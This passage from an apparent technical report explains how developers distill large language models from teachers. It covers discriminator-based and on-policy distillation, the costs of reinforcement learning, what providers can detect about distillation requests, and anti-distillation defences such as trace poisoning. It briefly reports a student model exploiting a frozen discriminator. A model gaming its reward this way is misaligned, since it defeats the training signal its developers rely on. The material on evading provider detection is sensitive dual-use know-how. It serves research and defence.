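Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a way to get a reward from the teacher's ordinary responses, without asking it to judge anything. They train a *discriminator*, a model that scores how much a response resembles the teacher's, and reward the student for raising that score. They call the method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. With *D* for the discriminator's score, y_T for a teacher response and y for a student response to the same prompt, the two models train against each other on one quantity:

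$$\max_{p_\theta}\ \min_{D}\ \mathbb E\Big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss from above, with the teacher's response always in the role of the preferred one. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers collect one teacher response to each prompt.
2. The student imitates these responses for one pass through the data, while the discriminator learns to tell them from the student's.
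3. The student then writes its own responses and trains on the discriminator's scores with GRPO.
4. After each batch, the discriminator trains on the student's new responses, so it keeps up as the student improves.

The last step prevents much of the exploitation that a fixed judge allows. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Starting with imitation also helped. Without it, the 7B student scored 49.7 instead of 50.8, which the researchers attribute to the discriminator having too easy a task at the start.

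The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, supplied responses to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the test, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each prompt and scored the students' responses against it. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on this scale.

| Student | Before training | Imitation only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
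| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat imitation for every student, and human raters mostly preferred its responses too. The 14B student even scored slightly higher than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But it was within two points of GPT-5-Chat before it had any of this training, so the test barely separates the two models and can't show that one has caught up with the other. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report by its GPT-4o score, which tends to inflate the results. They tested conversation and instruction following, so the experiment doesn't show whether a discriminator could transfer the ability to solve hard problems.

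In theory, a discriminator restores the teacher's ceiling completely. For a given student, the discriminator that minimizes the loss has the score

$$D^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

The average of this score over the student's own responses, ignoring the constant, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Raising the average therefore moves the student closer to the teacher, and an exact copy of the teacher scores highest. Answers get no reward for being correct, so if the teacher always gave 0 as the answer to the equation, a student that answered 1 would be easy to tell apart from the teacher and would lose reward, even if 1 were correct.

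### On-policy distillation

The ideal discriminator estimates, from text alone, a quantity that anyone with access to the teacher's token probabilities can compute directly. *On-policy distillation* does exactly that. The student writes a response, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and each token gets its own advantage:

$$A_t=\log p_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

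If the student gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is −2.30. Unlike GRPO, on-policy distillation can therefore reward good steps and penalize bad ones within a single response. It also trains the student on text like its own, including text that follows its own mistakes, which plain imitation doesn't do.

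The method needs the teacher's probability for text the teacher didn't write. *SODA* (2026) describes proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude as offering only generated text, so developers generally need an open-weight teacher to use this method. The teacher and student must also share a token vocabulary, as Yang and colleagues note in *Self-Distilled RLVR*.

A developer who has only a closed teacher's answers can also get token-level scores by showing the reference answer to a copy of the student and using that copy as the teacher. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The student had started to mention a "reference solution" that it couldn't see. They fixed this by using an outside check to determine whether a rollout's tokens become more or less likely, and the informed copy only to set how much each one changes.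 This way, the reference solution can't limit how far the student improves.

### Several teachers at once

Companies that have trained separate models for separate skills now commonly use on-policy distillation as a last step. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash. The method starts with several copies of one model that has finished imitation. Each copy goes through RL in a single area, such as mathematics or software engineering. The copies then teach the original model, which attempts tasks from every area while the teacher for that task's area scores its tokens.

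They compared this with other ways of combining skills, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. IFBench and IFEval test how well a model follows instructions. The figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 |
| Separate RL teachers | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 |
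| RL on all areas together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 |
| Imitating the teachers' text | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 |

Distillation closed 91% to 95% of the gap to the teachers in each of the three areas. Imitating the teachers' text worked about as well in mathematics and instruction following but much less well in software engineering, where a task can run to 50 rounds of interaction and errors would be expected to compound most. Distillation also needed far less practice than joint RL, though this comparison doesn't count the RL used to train the teachers.

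The method depended on the teachers sharing an origin with the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger and stronger model, the student scored 45.6% on AIME 2025 and 51.6% on AIME 2026, no better overall than before distillation. A variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position fell below 1%. The student initially diverged about five times as much from this teacher as from the original one, which led to penalties on many of the student's tokens. Guha and colleagues had found that the strongest teacher is not always the best one to imitate, and this is evidently also true when the teacher scores the student's own text.

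### Whether on-policy distillation can pass its teacher

Reverse KL is lowest when the student equals the teacher, so standard on-policy distillation has the teacher as its ceiling. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, express this in terms of RL with a KL penalty. On-policy distillation is the case with β = 1 and the reward

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

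Putting this into the earlier formula for the optimum, p_ref(y)e^{r/β}/Z, gives p_T(y), the teacher itself. Their proposal is to multiply the reward by a number λ greater than 1, which moves the optimum beyond the teacher:

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_T(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

Suppose RL raised a teacher's success rate on a question from 20% to 60% by multiplying the probability of every correct response by the same factor. With a λ of 1.5, the student's optimal success rate would be about 79%. Training with this λ amplifies whatever changes RL made to the teacher, so if RL had instead lowered the teacher's success rate from 20% to 10%, the student's optimum would be lower still, at about 7%.

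In experiments by Yang, Liu and colleagues, this was the only method that produced a single student better than all of its specialist teachers, in both mathematics and programming. The teachers were copies of the student that had been through RL, so the difference that the method exaggerated came from rewards based on outside checks. For a larger teacher, they got the best results by using the teacher's pre-RL version as the reference model. Few outsiders have that version of an open teacher, and nobody outside the company has it for a closed one.

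A simpler way past the ceiling is to put outside checks back into training. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that Xiaomi by default combined the teachers' token scores with other advantages, such as those GRPO computes from outcome rewards. The finished model beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, by at most 1.8 points, although Ma and colleagues' figures don't separate the effect of those rewards from chance. They also repeated the whole cycle with the 30B model, running RL again on copies of the distilled student, in mathematics and instruction following, and then distilling the improved copies back into it. On a scale where the original teachers score 1, RL produced new teachers that reached 1.030, and distillation from them raised the student from 0.937 to 0.986.

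### What a provider could observe

These methods differ widely in how many requests a closed teacher's provider sees. The table assumes 20,000 questions, 16 rollouts per question, one pass through the data, and one request for each item the teacher writes or judges.

| Reward signal | Requests to the teacher | When they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers as a key, or their likelihood | 20,000 | before RL |
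| Rubrics from the teacher, applied by another judge | 20,000 | before RL |
| Discriminator | 20,000 | before RL |
| Local reward model | one per judgment collected | mostly before RL |
| Teacher scores every rollout | 320,000 | throughout RL |
| Teacher checks every rubric criterion separately | 2.4 million | throughout RL |
| On-policy distillation from an open-weight model | none | – |

Answer keys, likelihood rewards and discriminators need only ordinary responses to ordinary questions. A developer collecting data for imitation would send the same kinds of requests, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) notes that GAD can reuse the same responses throughout training. The provider therefore can't tell from the requests whether RL will follow.

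Grading is more visible because the requests contain responses that another model wrote, often many attempts at one question, and may continue for as long as RL does. Anthropic says that high volume in a few narrow areas and highly repetitive prompts are typical signs of distillation. But companies also use strong models to grade their own chatbots, and those requests can look much the same. The Frontier Model Forum lists both automated grading and discriminator training among the methods of adversarial distillation, and warns that both also have benign uses, which makes detection hard.

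## How much data, computing and money the process takes

Per question, RL takes far more computing than imitation and gives the student far less information. Developers have still run RL successfully for a few thousand dollars or less, but they started from models that others had paid to train.

### Information in a trace and in a reward

The unit of information is the bit, which is how much a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If a student succeeds with probability *p*, finding out whether one rollout succeeded gives

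$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when the student succeeds half the time, 0.47 at a success rate of 10%, and 0.08 at 1%. A failure that was almost certain in advance carries hardly any information.

A trace contains much more information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines, puts the usual loss on language-model training data at about one bit per token. By that estimate, a trace of 8,000 tokens holds about 8,000 bits. A student would need all of them only if it had to memorize the trace word for word, and many of them concern wording.

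A longer rollout doesn't raise the limit for RL. GRPO's update for a rollout is a direction *S*, which would make the rollout more likely, multiplied by the advantage *A*. The student could compute *S* without any outside help, because *S* depends only on the student's parameters and its own text. Everything the update carries about *R*, the rule that decides which responses earn a reward, therefore comes through *A*:

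$$I(S\!\cdot\!A\,;\,R)\;\le\;H(A)\;\le\;\log_2 B$$

*I* stands for shared information and *B* for the number of values the advantage can take. With two values, pass and fail, the limit is one bit. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 could supply up to 3.3 bits. The limit is much higher in on-policy distillation because the teacher scores every token separately.

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit per rollout, the rewards gave R1-Zero at most as much information as about 670 traces of 8,000 tokens contain. Yet its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. One likely reason is that every reward bit concerns whether the model's own attempt worked, which is the most useful information for improving it. Another is that the base model could already do much of the reasoning and only had to do it more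 often. The number of bits measures how much information a student could absorb, so it is a poor guide to how much the student will improve.

The number of bits the rewards supply predicts how many parameters RL has to change. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest form of LoRA adds about 3 million trainable parameters to this model and worked as well as updating all 8 billion.

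### One trace against sixteen rollouts

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it writes. Training on a token takes about three times as many, because the software also has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. For a student with 7 billion parameters and texts of 8,000 tokens, this gives

$$\text{imitating one trace: }\ 6\times(7\times10^{9})\times8{,}000\approx3.4\times10^{14}$$

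$$\text{16 rollouts and their update: }\ 16\times(2+6)\times(7\times10^{9})\times8{,}000\approx7.2\times10^{15}$$

The RL group takes about 21 times as many operations as the trace. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, points out that people discuss this cost per sample and tend to forget the information per sample. He multiplies the two:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{operation}}=\frac{\text{samples}}{\text{operation}}\times\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

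The trace holds up to 8,000 bits and the sixteen rewards together hold up to 16, so imitation can supply about 10,000 times as much information per operation. If the student succeeds only 1% of the time, the ratio is 12 times larger.

Real RL runs cost more than you would expect from this count of operations, mainly because generating text uses chips inefficiently. In imitation, the whole trace exists in advance, so a chip can process thousands of its tokens at once, but a rollout has to be generated one token at a time. For each new token, the chip reads all the student's parameters from memory, about 14 gigabytes for a 7B model at two bytes per parameter. Generating many rollouts in parallel lets them share each read, but they differ in length, so in a simple setup most of the hardware sits idle until the few longest ones finish.

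Groups in which every rollout fails also use computing. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success. Even if the developer skips the update for those groups, each useful group then takes about 52 times as much computing as imitating a trace. A KL penalty adds one more pass through the reference model for every token. The formulas above leave out the extra computing that long texts need to relate each token to all the earlier ones.

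LoRA makes RL cheaper, though it reduces the number of operations only modestly. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA training takes slightly more than two thirds of the operations of full training. LoRA doesn't reduce the operations needed to generate the rollouts, so the total for an RL group drops by only about a quarter. The saving in memory is more important. Full training usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running it.

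Imitation can still cost more than RL when the developer has to buy the teacher's text and the task is easy to practise. *Rec-R1* (2025), a paper on training a language model to work with a recommendation system, estimates that imitating examples bought from GPT-4o cost about $15.60 in total. RL matched the result after 210 seconds on two A100 chips, for $0.48. Practising long mathematical reasoning costs much more.

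### Three cheap runs of 2025

Three small models from 2025, each with 1.5 billion parameters, became standard examples of how little RL can cost. The last two columns give percentage scores on AIME 2024.

| Model | Starting point | Training data | Stated cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's 1.5B student of R1 | 40,000 problems | $4,500 | 28.8 | 43.1 |
| Tina, best version | DeepSeek's 1.5B student of R1 | 7,000 problems | $9 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
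| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mostly public datasets | $7,800 | 6.7 | 80.3 |

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR with RL alone, on contest problems with known answers, for 3,800 A100 hours. They estimated that copying R1's RL setup would have taken at least 70,000 hours, even for a model this small. They saved most of that time by starting from a student that had already imitated R1 and by allowing only short responses at first. They raised the limit to 16,000 tokens after 1,040 steps and to 24,000 after 1,520. The model scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 40.0%.

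The run also shows how inefficiently RL uses chips. According to the model's card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, each step used 1,024 rollouts in the first stage and 2,048 later, which makes roughly 2.5 million in total. If every rollout had reached its length limit, the run would have needed about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. At their advertised top speed, A100s could do about ten times as many in the 3,800 chip-hours the run took. Actual responses were shorter than the limit, so the chips must have done useful arithmetic well under a tenth of the time.

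In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) cut costs much further by using LoRA, only four rollouts per question, and two L40S chips that rent for about a dollar an hour each. Reproducing their best model costs $8 for training and $1 for testing.

Finding that model cost more than $9, however, because the researchers saved versions throughout each run and picked the one with the best benchmark scores. Training and testing all the versions from the chosen model's run cost $31, and all of the paper's experiments together cost $526.

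The size of the model's improvement is also uncertain. The AIME score of Tina's best version corresponds to 13 of 30 problems, compared with 7 for the starting model, apparently with one attempt at each. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores on small benchmarks such as AIME had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. They also retested several models that other teams had made by applying RL to DeepSeek's students, and found little or no statistically significant gain. The results that didn't hold up included those of Open-RS, the project whose training questions Tina's best version used.

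Tina's average over six benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. This is better evidence than AIME alone, but choosing the best version by its scores on those same benchmarks inflates the gain. DeepScaleR's gain is more believable because Luo and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem and their model improved on all five benchmarks they used.

### VibeThinker and the price of both stages

VibeThinker-1.5B is the most relevant of the three because its reported cost covers both imitation and RL. Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained it at the Chinese company Sina Weibo in about 3,900 H800 GPU hours, which they priced at $2 an hour, or about $7,800 in total (*Tiny Model, Big Logic*, 2025).

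They designed the imitation stage to produce a student that could solve problems in many ways. While the student was training, they measured its pass@k in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, saved the best version for each subject, and averaged the parameters of those four versions. In the RL stage, they multiplied GRPO's advantages by a weight that depends on the student's success rate *p* on the question:

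$$w=\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\Big[p\log\tfrac{p}{0.5}+(1-p)\log\tfrac{1-p}{0.5}\Big]\Big)$$

The bracket is zero when the student succeeds half the time, and it grows as the student becomes more reliably right or wrong. Apart from the choice of units, it equals one bit minus H(p), so the training concentrates on the questions whose rewards carry the most information.

After training that cost a few thousand dollars, VibeThinker scored 74.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.0% for the original R1, which is more than 400 times its size. It did much worse than R1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of science knowledge, where it scored 46.7% and R1 scored 71.5%.

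Leaked test questions could explain some of the mathematics result. Xu, Zhou and colleagues reply that their base model came out in September 2024, before AIME 2025 took place. That rules out leakage into the base model, but not into the data for imitation and RL, which they assembled later. Their stronger argument is that they removed training examples that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, although that filter would miss a reworded problem.

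### Costs missing from the totals

All three totals cover chip rental and little else. They leave out researchers' salaries and, most importantly, the cost of making the models that the developers started from. DeepScaleR and Tina started from a model trained on R1's outputs, so their totals exclude the cost of R1 and its base model. VibeThinker's team calls its imitation stage distillation, and its $7,800 total covers training on the text but not any cost of producing it.

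Failed runs are harder to count. For Tina, all the experiments together cost 58 times as much as reproducing the best result. When developers publish only the final run, readers have to guess this ratio. Methods of counting also differ a good deal, so a project that counts its costs more fully can easily look more expensive than others. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the cost of its search over four settings and of choosing which saved version to keep. Its comparison with earlier projects mixes figures reported by their teams with its own estimates. Open-Reasoner-Zero published no running times, so the paper based that estimate on the training settings in the project's code.

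### Small runs in 2026

More recent projects have continued in the same price range. *R2-Write* (2026) applied both stages to open-ended writing, using Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It is useful because it reports the stages separately:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing rubrics with Claude | $81 |
| Judge model used in building the data | $52 |
| Imitation | 40 A100 hours |
| RL | 580 A100 hours |

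RL took 94% of the computing, more than fourteen times as much as the imitation stage. At the hourly price paid for DeepScaleR, both stages together would cost about $730. On HelloBench, a test of long writing, RL raised the 8B student from 80.3 to 82.0 and the 4B student from 76.4 to 79.2. These gains are small for that much computing, though imitation had already made the easier improvements.

Training a narrow skill takes even less computing. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) used RL to train small models to summarize unfinished reasoning so that another model could continue it. Its 80-step runs took 8 to 18 hours of H100 time.

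VibeThinker has a successor with 3 billion parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that the model competes with leading models on many verifiable reasoning tasks but still trails the largest systems on a benchmark that relies heavily on knowledge.

### R1's cost and the argument over $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating the imitation data took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of about 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000, of which the data accounts for only about $10,000. These figures don't include DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used A100s.

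DeepSeek's much better-known figure of $5.6 million is its price for training V3, the base model for R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the computing used in pre-training. That implies about 2.7 million chip-hours of pre-training, or $5.3 million at the same hourly price, which is close to DeepSeek's figure.

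In their advisory on Chinese distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI object that the $5.6 million figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through extensive distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the base model's training data.

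If the agencies are right about the distillation, they are also right that the figure is incomplete, since it covers only chip time. The amount missing depends on what "true cost" means. Buying the text might not have cost much. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $10,000. But if the true cost is what DeepSeek would have had to spend to develop the same abilities without American models, it could be far larger and is much harder to estimate. The same objection would apply to DeepScaleR, whose $4,500 figure includes none of the cost of R1.

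Even the full cost of R1's post-training is a poor guide to what leading companies now spend. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL computing between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. CNAS wrote in 2026 that measuring the effect of distillation properly would take training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How gains flatten as computing grows

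Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out what additional RL buys. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*C* is the computing spent so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and *A* is the upper limit that the success rate approaches during training. (*A* and *B* have new meanings here.) The model has made half of the possible gain when *C* reaches C_mid, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

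Suppose a student starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 hours and *B* is 2.

| Hours of RL | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 45% |
| 4,000 | 54% |
| 8,000 | 58.2% |
| 16,000 | 59.5% |

The last doubling costs 8,000 hours, as much as all the training before it, and adds 1.3 points.

Stable runs followed the curve closely enough that later results could be predicted from earlier ones. In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Repeating a run changed the fitted ceiling by about 0.02, or two percentage points.

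The ceiling depends on the model, data and method, so a developer can raise it. With the researchers' early method, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer responses and using larger batches both slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A small developer who compares methods in short runs may therefore choose one that does worse in a long run. Many other adjustments mainly changed how fast the student approached its ceiling.

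Using a bigger model helped most. The much larger Llama-4 Scout outperformed the 8B model after one sixth as much RL computing. A company that can afford it may do better to spend some of the money for more RL on a stronger starting model.

Few academic projects would ever see the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it appears only late, well beyond what most projects with limited computing can reach. Before that, a simpler rule fits well:

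$$R(C)=R_0+b\,\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here R₀ is the success rate at a chosen amount of computing, C_ref, and *b* sets the slope. Each doubling of computing adds the same number of points, so if one doubling adds three points, the next three take as much computing as all the training so far. The rule predicted mathematics results reliably for up to twice the computing used to fit it, but was less reliable for programming and planning.

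Both curves describe success on tasks like those used in training. They don't show whether RL gives the student new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, and they don't account for what it takes to supply the tasks.

### How much teacher text developers use

CNAS cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that R1's own imitation data totaled 6.4 billion tokens. DeepSeek counted about 4.3 billion tokens in the roughly 800,000 examples it used to train its smaller student models. At an average of 8,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples would total 6.4 billion tokens, so the two figures may differ only in the assumed length of an example.

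The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 were much larger. Three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Lambert estimates at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The total is 23 to 62 times Epoch's figure for R1.

By CNAS's own numbers, an equal third for each company would be 50 to 133 billion tokens. That is 8 to 21 times R1's data, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS says. The shares also weren't equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's imitation data.

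The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how useful they are. Many exchanges could repeat similar material or lack the teacher's reasoning, and a developer may discard much of what it collects. Lambert estimates that typical imitation datasets contain around a million prompts with high-quality responses.

Training on this much text costs much less than buying it. If H800s run at 40% of their top speed, a 7B student needs about 190 chip-hours for one pass through 6.4 billion tokens, which costs less than $400. At $10 per million tokens, the text would cost $64,000. Under the same assumptions, training on 400 billion tokens would cost about $24,000, and the text would cost $4 million.

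### Which input runs out first

A small developer that wants a model good at contest mathematics can now afford both the imitation and the RL stages, but it still depends on other companies for pre-trained models and for either teachers or their outputs, which it can't afford to produce itself. Cheap RL on a 1.5B model has not made up for the knowledge that such a model lacks. Computing becomes the main constraint when a small developer wants to work with larger models or find out which method is best in the long run. One experiment of 16,000 chip-hours, the size Khatri and colleagues used for many of their comparisons, would cost $32,000 even at $2 per chip-hour.

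Large developers can train their own base models and use an earlier model as the teacher, so they are more likely to run short of computing for rollouts and of good tasks. Lambert says that getting prompts is now often the hardest part of building a dataset for imitation, especially prompts that come with environments suitable for later RL. He also says that RL now contributes a larger share of a model's final performance than it used to. If so, teacher text makes up a smaller share of the total cost than before.

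CNAS argues that large Chinese companies can't buy enough advanced chips because of export controls, and that distillation spares their limited computing because the teacher generates its text on American machines. Imitation can also greatly reduce the computing needed for the RL that follows, because fewer groups of rollouts fail completely. With a 7B student, 8,000-token rollouts and groups of 16, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% saves enough computing per useful group to imitate about 330 traces.

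## What hiding or degrading the reasoning achieves once the student is trained by reinforcement learning

A provider that doesn't want competitors to train their models on its model's outputs can hide the reasoning, or show an altered version that makes imitation less effective. Researchers usually measure the harm to the student right after imitation. But a developer who can afford RL will continue training the student, and the harm doesn't necessarily last through RL.

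### OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with visible outputs

In November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of what its hidden reasoning would add to the outputs that users already see. Every training run began with the same pre-trained student. Baseline students learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, and OpenAI compared them with students that had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The tasks were coding and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a student trained on such harmless work would also pick up skills useful in cyberattacks.

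According to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, students trained on exact reasoning traces usually did better after imitation than students trained on visible outputs. After further training, they were ahead only with the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested, and the students of visible outputs did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a news agency story, specifies that the further training was RL and that the computing was the inference budget, meaning how much computing a student may use while answering. Its wording is more favorable to the exact traces, since it says their advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets" rather than only at the highest. Neither account gives scores, so they report which students led but not by how much. The RL may also have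 been brief, since O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, calls it "lightweight", and a longer run might have changed the order again.

The length of the students' responses may explain the reversal. A student trained on exact traces probably learns to reason at length, which hurts it if it runs out of budget before reaching an answer. Griot and colleagues saw something similar when small students of a teacher with long outputs kept hitting the length limit. If this explanation is right, the largest budget matters most for security, because somebody planning a cyberattack can let a model run for a long time.

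According to Okdiario, OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result at the largest budget supports this, although OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private. The baseline was also demanding, because a student trained on visible outputs already sees much of the teacher's method in a coding task. Unlike a mathematics problem, a coding task includes tool interactions that can show which files the teacher opened, which commands it ran and which fix worked.

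### How much a summary gives away

Researchers at Cornell Tech found that, with imitation alone, a 7B student scored 77.6% on MATH-500 when trained on reconstructed reasoning traces, compared with 56.8% when trained on only the answers and summaries that a commercial model had shown.

Javaheri and colleagues also tested reconstructed traces with RL, using Llama-3.2-3B as the student. When the teacher was an open Qwen model, the student trained on reconstructed traces scored lower after imitation than the one trained on full traces. After RL, the two scored about the same on the two harder mathematics benchmarks, and both beat a student trained with RL but no teacher. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. For Gemini Flash 3.6, the researchers had no full traces for comparison.

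A control experiment suggests that the benefit came from the summaries. When the reconstructing model wrote its traces without them, imitating those traces gave the student no advantage after RL on the harder problems.

These problems were fairly easy for the commercial models, though. In the main experiment's setting, Claude's hidden traces had a median length of only 175 tokens, and even at maximum effort the median was 430. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens. A summary of a trace as short as Claude's can't leave out very much, while a summary of a 6,000-token trace has to leave out most of it.

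A second round of imitation and RL on harder questions improved both students of the open teacher, and the one trained on full traces gained a small lead. The first round may have been too short to show the benefit of the full traces. This would fit OpenAI's result that exact traces helped only the students with the most room to reason. Hiding the reasoning may matter little on problems that take a paragraph to solve but a good deal on those that take pages. The traces from Claude can't settle this, since even those written at maximum effort were short.

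### How defences alter the teacher's text

Summaries remove information, but other defences try to keep it and make it harder to learn from. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) describe the aim as poisoning the traces so that students learn badly from them while the teacher performs as well as before.

*Antidistillation sampling* does this while the teacher is writing. A provider can't know which student will imitate the text, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in and estimates how much harm each possible next token would do to it as training data. It then shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the harmful tokens. In simplified form, with h(v) for the estimated harm of token *v*, the teacher draws from

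$$p_\lambda(v)\;\propto\;p_T(v)\,e^{\lambda h(v)}$$

The number λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and λh is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Their probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64. A token that started at 0.0001 would still be very rare, so most of the text stays plausible.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that anti-distillation sampling can make the teacher switch languages while reasoning about an English question. The paper argues that checking the teacher's accuracy is therefore not enough, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be unpleasant or useless to read.

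*Trace rewriting* changes the teacher's reasoning text after it is generated and leaves the teacher itself unchanged. In one version from *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), an assistant model rewords the trace to keep its meaning but make it less useful as training data. Another version searches numerically for damaging changes, again with a stand-in student. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) trains a small model to remove the teacher's self-talk and reorder the intermediate conclusions. A human reader can still find every conclusion, and the paper reports that the changes consistently disrupt imitation.

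Li and colleagues' experiments with damaged traces suggest that changing the order of the steps harms the student more than removing reasoning words. Their student lost about ten points when they shuffled the steps of its training traces, but hardly anything when they removed half of the sentences with typical reasoning words.

Most of this evidence concerns students that only imitate. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, from October 2026, still defines the adversary as someone who collects traces and trains a student to predict their tokens. Javaheri and colleagues say that every earlier evaluation they know of stopped after this imitation training, including one in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026.

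### Antidistillation sampling before and after RL

Javaheri and colleagues trained students on text from antidistillation sampling at several strengths, then trained them further with RL. The low setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% in relative terms, so a teacher that had solved 60% of the problems would solve 54%. The mild setting reduced it by 30%, and the high setting reduced it by 86% for the Qwen student's teacher. The table gives average percent accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

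| Student | Text it imitated | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | none | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| | unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| | low setting | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| | mild setting | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| | high setting | 13.1 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| | unaltered | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| | low setting | 17.1 | 22.3 |
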